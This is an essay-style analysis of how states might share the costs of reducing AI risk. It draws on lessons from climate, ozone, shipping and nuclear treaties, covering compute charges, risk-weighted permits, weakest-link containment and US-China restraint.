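Carbon dioxide from one country warms all the others, and a model built in one country can help criminals attack hospitals in another. In both cases, a state that acts alone pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Sometimes that part still exceeds the cost. The economist Scott Barrett, writing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Global public goods cross cutting issues*, cites a 1988 American estimate that halving its own emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals would have brought the United States benefits worth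 65 times the cost, even if no other country had joined. With a treaty the ratio rose to 170, so the United States still had good reason to want others to take part.

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, dealt with free-riding partly by binding no one until at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. An AI agreement could make its cost shares conditional too, but it would need a higher threshold. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in 2025, so it would meet a two-thirds threshold by itself. China had 15 per cent, so only a threshold above 85 per cent would ensure that neither country was bound without the other.

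A carbon tax can send factories abroad, and a charge on training could drive developers abroad too. Barrett points out that this movement, called leakage, helps in one way, by making trade restrictions a more believable threat. Countries that refuse to trade with a country outside the agreement lose business themselves, so they may be tempted to back down. But if they would otherwise lose industry to that country, they are better off carrying out the threat. Charges on developers can therefore work despite leakage if the countries that impose them also restrict chip sales to countries that don't.

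The fourth similarity is that both activities involve a measurable physical quantity. Christoph compares cloud providers' usage records to measurements of emissions at a smokestack. Such records are good enough for a domestic charge, because a tax office can demand them, but they are less useful between rival states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that international proposals rely on chips that meter their own use and on cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. Neither yet meets the standard that governance would require.

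Shipping negotiators had a similar problem with oil tankers, which flushed oily water into the sea. For decades they tried to limit the quantity, but nobody could monitor it. In the 1970s a new treaty instead required separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see whether a ship had them, and ports could turn away ships that didn't. Barrett describes compliance as perfect. States that can't measure one another's compute could likewise agree on equipment requirements, such as security standards for data centres. Each owner would pay for its own equipment, so there would be no shared cost to divide.

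Compute, like emissions, must also be assigned to a place. According to *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024), climate treaties usually count emissions where a factory operates, not where its customers live. The equivalent for AI is to charge for training where it happens, even if most users are abroad. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave users at most moderate responsibility for any of the risks, which supports that choice.

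### A tonne of carbon and a unit of compute

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so companies can trade emission permits without making the climate worse. The risk from a unit of compute, however, depends on who uses it. Suppose a careful developer with a risk weight of 0.5 sells permits for 10 units of compute to a careless one with a weight of 2. Total compute stays the same, but the risk-weighted compute for those 10 units rises from 5 to 20. If the permits covered risk-weighted compute instead, the seller would have 5 to sell, and the buyer could run 2.5 units of compute with them.

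Christoph recommends the carbon model but accepts that "compute is not harm" and so proposes risk weights. Shares based on contribution to the risk therefore carry over from climate policy, but only if assessors can judge the risk reasonably well, which will be difficult. The think tank IAPS, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, considers AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

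(The comparison is much closer for the emissions that AI itself causes. Bornstein and Bedi designed their allowances partly to save energy, and a unit of electricity from a coal plant does the same damage whether a careful or a careless company uses it.)

A tonne emitted in three years will also have about the same effect as a tonne emitted today, whereas the same amount of compute will probably produce a more capable model by then. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the compute used to train a model, and points out that models would keep improving under the cap as data and algorithms improved. Several proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* call for regularly revising compute thresholds for the same reason.

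A climate treaty can fix national cost shares for a decade, but an AI agreement should probably revise its shares every year or two. A developer that needed less compute for an equally capable model might fall below a compute threshold and owe nothing.

### When one system is enough

Warming depends on how much all countries have emitted in total, so if one country misses its target, others can make up for it by cutting more. An AI catastrophe, however, might come from a single system. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6 per cent. If one developer becomes reckless and its risk rises to 50 per cent, the other nine can't make up for it, because the chance of catastrophe would still be 50 per cent even if they removed all of their own risk.

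An AI agreement therefore can't let some developers neglect safeguards because others are doing more than their share. Every developer of dangerous models needs a minimum level of protection, though someone else may pay for it. Dividing a carbon budget, the amount that humanity can still emit before passing a temperature limit, also doesn't work as a model for AI. Equal shares per person make sense for carbon because each tonne uses up some of the budget, whereas training a safe model doesn't use up a shared allowance.

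Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by how countries' contributions combine. Some depend on total effort, some on the weakest participant and some on the best single effort. Suppose three states spend 10, 4 and 1 on protection, and a donor offers another 3:

| What protection depends on | Now | If the first state gets the extra 3 | If the third state gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
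| Total effort | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Weakest participant | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Best single effort | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The benefit of cutting emissions depends on the total cut, so countries can make cuts wherever they are cheapest and divide the cost by another rule, such as past emissions or ability to pay.

Containing dangerous models depends mostly on the least secure participant that holds one. If thieves can copy a model from one badly guarded data centre, better security elsewhere won't help. Richer states therefore have reason to pay for safeguards in poorer states that hold such models, even if the poorer states created the risk.

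Barrett's clearest example of this type is disease eradication, and the smallpox campaign shows how hard it can be to raise the money. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, including $150 million for the United States, while international aid for the campaign totaled about $100 million over ten years. Yet only a third of that aid was compulsory, the voluntary money arrived slowly, and poor countries bore two thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders, so the campaign nearly failed. States that want to contain dangerous models should therefore make contributions compulsory, even when every payer would gain.

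The benefit of safety research can depend on the best single effort. An American charity funded the research behind both main polio vaccines, which the rest of the world could then use. Whether a state will fund such work alone depends on how much it gains. Suppose a research programme is worth $8 billion to one state, $3 billion to a second and $1 billion to a third. If the programme costs $5 billion, the first state has reason to fund it alone. If it costs $10 billion, no state does, although together they would gain $12 billion. Dividing the cost in proportion to benefit would give payments of about $6.7 billion, $2.5 billion and $0.8 billion, and each state would gain more than it paid.

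*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint Safety Project that would pool contributions. Its safety findings would be public, but member states could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. That would give states a reason to contribute, since non-members would not get the same terms.

A safety method does little good if a reckless developer ignores it, just as a vaccine doesn't eradicate a disease until enough people everywhere have received it. The leading states may therefore have to pay both for the research and for helping weaker participants use it. Much safety research advances through many small results, so total effort matters and smaller contributors are useful too.

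### What past development leaves behind

Some of the carbon dioxide that factories emitted a century ago is still warming the planet, so cumulative emissions are a reasonable basis for dividing climate costs. Cumulative compute is a poor basis for dividing the costs of mitigating AI risk, because a company that trained a large model in 2020 and has since withdrawn it adds almost nothing to today's danger.

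Past development still matters where its effects last. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it could continue to owe a charge for the copies in circulation. The charge should fall as other developers release stronger models, because the old model then adds less to the danger.

The leading companies and states also owe their present wealth and technical lead partly to earlier unrestricted development. This is a reason to charge them more, but current revenue and national income already reflect much of the wealth, so a separate charge for history would count it twice. That objection does not apply to the technical lead, because a country that agrees to stop while it is behind gives up a chance that the leader has already used. It can reasonably ask for something in return. Developing countries made a similar argument about industrialisation.

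In one respect, historical responsibility would be easier to defend for AI than for emissions. A common objection in the climate debate is that earlier emitters didn't know the harm they were doing. Developers training frontier models today can't say the same. Finke notes that many leading AI figures from the United States and China have signed a statement that puts AI's risks on a level with nuclear war. If governments keep good records of who releases which models, a future claim for lasting damage would have a firmer basis than most claims about nineteenth-century coal.

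### Two powers and the cost of falling behind

Almost every country emits enough greenhouse gas to have a part in climate negotiations, but very few can build frontier AI. Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules can focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each sensitive good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

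Agreement should be easier when few countries are involved. If two countries limit pollution together and one cheats, the other usually has good reason to stop cooperating, so its threat to do so is believable. In a large group, Barrett argues, the remaining members may hurt themselves more by retaliating than by continuing to cooperate. Other countries went ahead with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change even after the United States refused to join. The United States and China could therefore bargain directly over how to divide restraint in AI development, and reserve formulas that cover every country for shared costs such as monitoring.

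The drawback is that everyone else has less influence. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) credits India, supported by other developing countries, with much of the special treatment that the 2015 Paris Agreement gives them. Developed countries "should" lead with economy-wide emissions cuts, while the agreement only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets. India had bargaining power because its emissions were large.

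In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter to AI the way they matter to emissions. A poor country's case for paying less for AI safety therefore rests mainly on fairness, unless the leading states need its chips, land or cooperation with inspections.

Falling behind is also more dangerous in AI. A country that cuts its emissions may lose some industry, but it doesn't usually become easier to attack. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and recommends letting states leave an AI treaty at four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. Leaving the Paris Agreement takes a year, and in that time a rival seven months behind could catch up.

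Climate treaties could let some countries cut emissions while others kept emitting. Rivals in AI are unlikely to accept a similar arrangement, even if they agree to pay unequal shares of the cost of mitigation.

### How Kyoto and Paris divided the work

Kyoto set binding targets for 38 industrialised countries and none for the rest. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, explains that this gave more than 150 countries an incentive to free-ride and left the 38 unsure whether their efforts would be enough. The exemption was understandable because clean energy was expensive, poor people spend more of their income on energy, and most poor countries had done little to cause the problem.

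China joined the Kyoto Protocol without having to cut its emissions. American politicians objected that their own industry would face limits while China's grew by burning coal, and the United States never ratified the treaty. The dispute continued, and Perlo reports that in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act".

The Paris Agreement avoided the dispute by dropping the lists. Each country chooses its own pledge and whether to call itself developed or developing. The agreement applies their differing responsibilities "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase that entered the talks in 2014 soon after a joint statement by the United States and China. Rajamani explains that both sides could accept the phrase because China and India could argue that it changed nothing, while the United States could argue that a country's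 duties now grew with its economy.

This ambiguity made it easier for countries to sign, but it also let them promise too little. For AI, self-chosen pledges might work for funding research, since every contribution helps. They are a poor way to set safeguards when a single weak pledge could put everyone at risk.

In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice removed some of the ambiguity. It described a spectrum from developed states to the least developed, with states in between that have grown considerably since 1992 and now have the means to do more. The description seems to fit China. Judge Xue, who is Chinese, objected that about 110 developing countries fall into this middle group and that the court gave no clear criteria for identifying it.

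The court counted past emissions, which neither Kyoto nor Paris mentions, but it didn't calculate anyone's share. Matthias Petel points out in *Cooperation Without Justice?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that it didn't choose between equal emissions per person and grandfathering, which would give very different results. It left such questions to national courts, which have often preferred the least restrictive rule.

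The opinion concerns the environment, so it gives no state a direct claim over AI. But its emphasis on a state's capabilities in judging how much care that state must take would transfer well. Applied to AI, it would place the heaviest duty of supervision on states that host frontier developers and have the experts to check them, and nobody would need to calculate historical shares.

Three decades of climate talks have not produced an agreed formula, and AI may leave much less time. *Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety*, a forum post, warns that AI could compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training by 2027. That date may be too early, but the concern about speed is a good reason to start with an existing scale, such as the one used to set UN dues, and improve it later.

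### Which treaty to copy

People who recommend the climate model for AI take different parts of it. Christoph would adopt its permit market. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* draws on its scientific assessments and regularly updated rules. Perlo admires how governments began negotiating before scientists had reached a strong consensus, but considers the results a bleak precedent. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, in Pearls and Irritations, would combine the flexible commitments of Paris with the testing, limits and verification of nuclear treaties. Of these four, only Christoph's proposal would do much to settle who pays.

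Belfield prefers the nuclear model because advanced chips, like nuclear material, are scarce, expensive and hard to hide in large quantities. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also looks to security agreements, because AI has both civilian and military uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the objection that governments don't agree about the dangers of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Nuclear treaties are also a better guide to inspections and matched limits than to dividing costs among many developers.

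The ozone treaty has the best record, but it addressed an easier problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to a clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for developing countries. An AI agreement could copy the financial help but would lack the other two. Anomaly finds Barrett's account of the treaty's trade sanctions plausible but incomplete, because ozone-depleting chemicals also had fairly cheap and effective substitutes. A refrigerator company could switch to another gas and keep selling refrigerators, but a developer that gives up its most capable model has nothing equivalent to sell.

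It seems best to divide costs by following a different precedent for each task. Arms control fits restraint between the United States and China, because neither will stop for long unless the other does. The ozone treaty is a better model for containment, since it helped poorer countries meet a common standard and penalised countries that stayed out. Climate policy is most useful within a single country, where the government can make developers pay for the risk they create.

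Whichever model they choose, states will need a way to change the terms. Finke surveyed treaties on arms, climate and ozone and found that none specified the conditions under which it would end altogether. For AI, Finke recommends limiting development for a fixed period while a new organisation works out when it could safely resume. States could revise their cost shares at the same time, because by then they should know more about which systems are dangerous.
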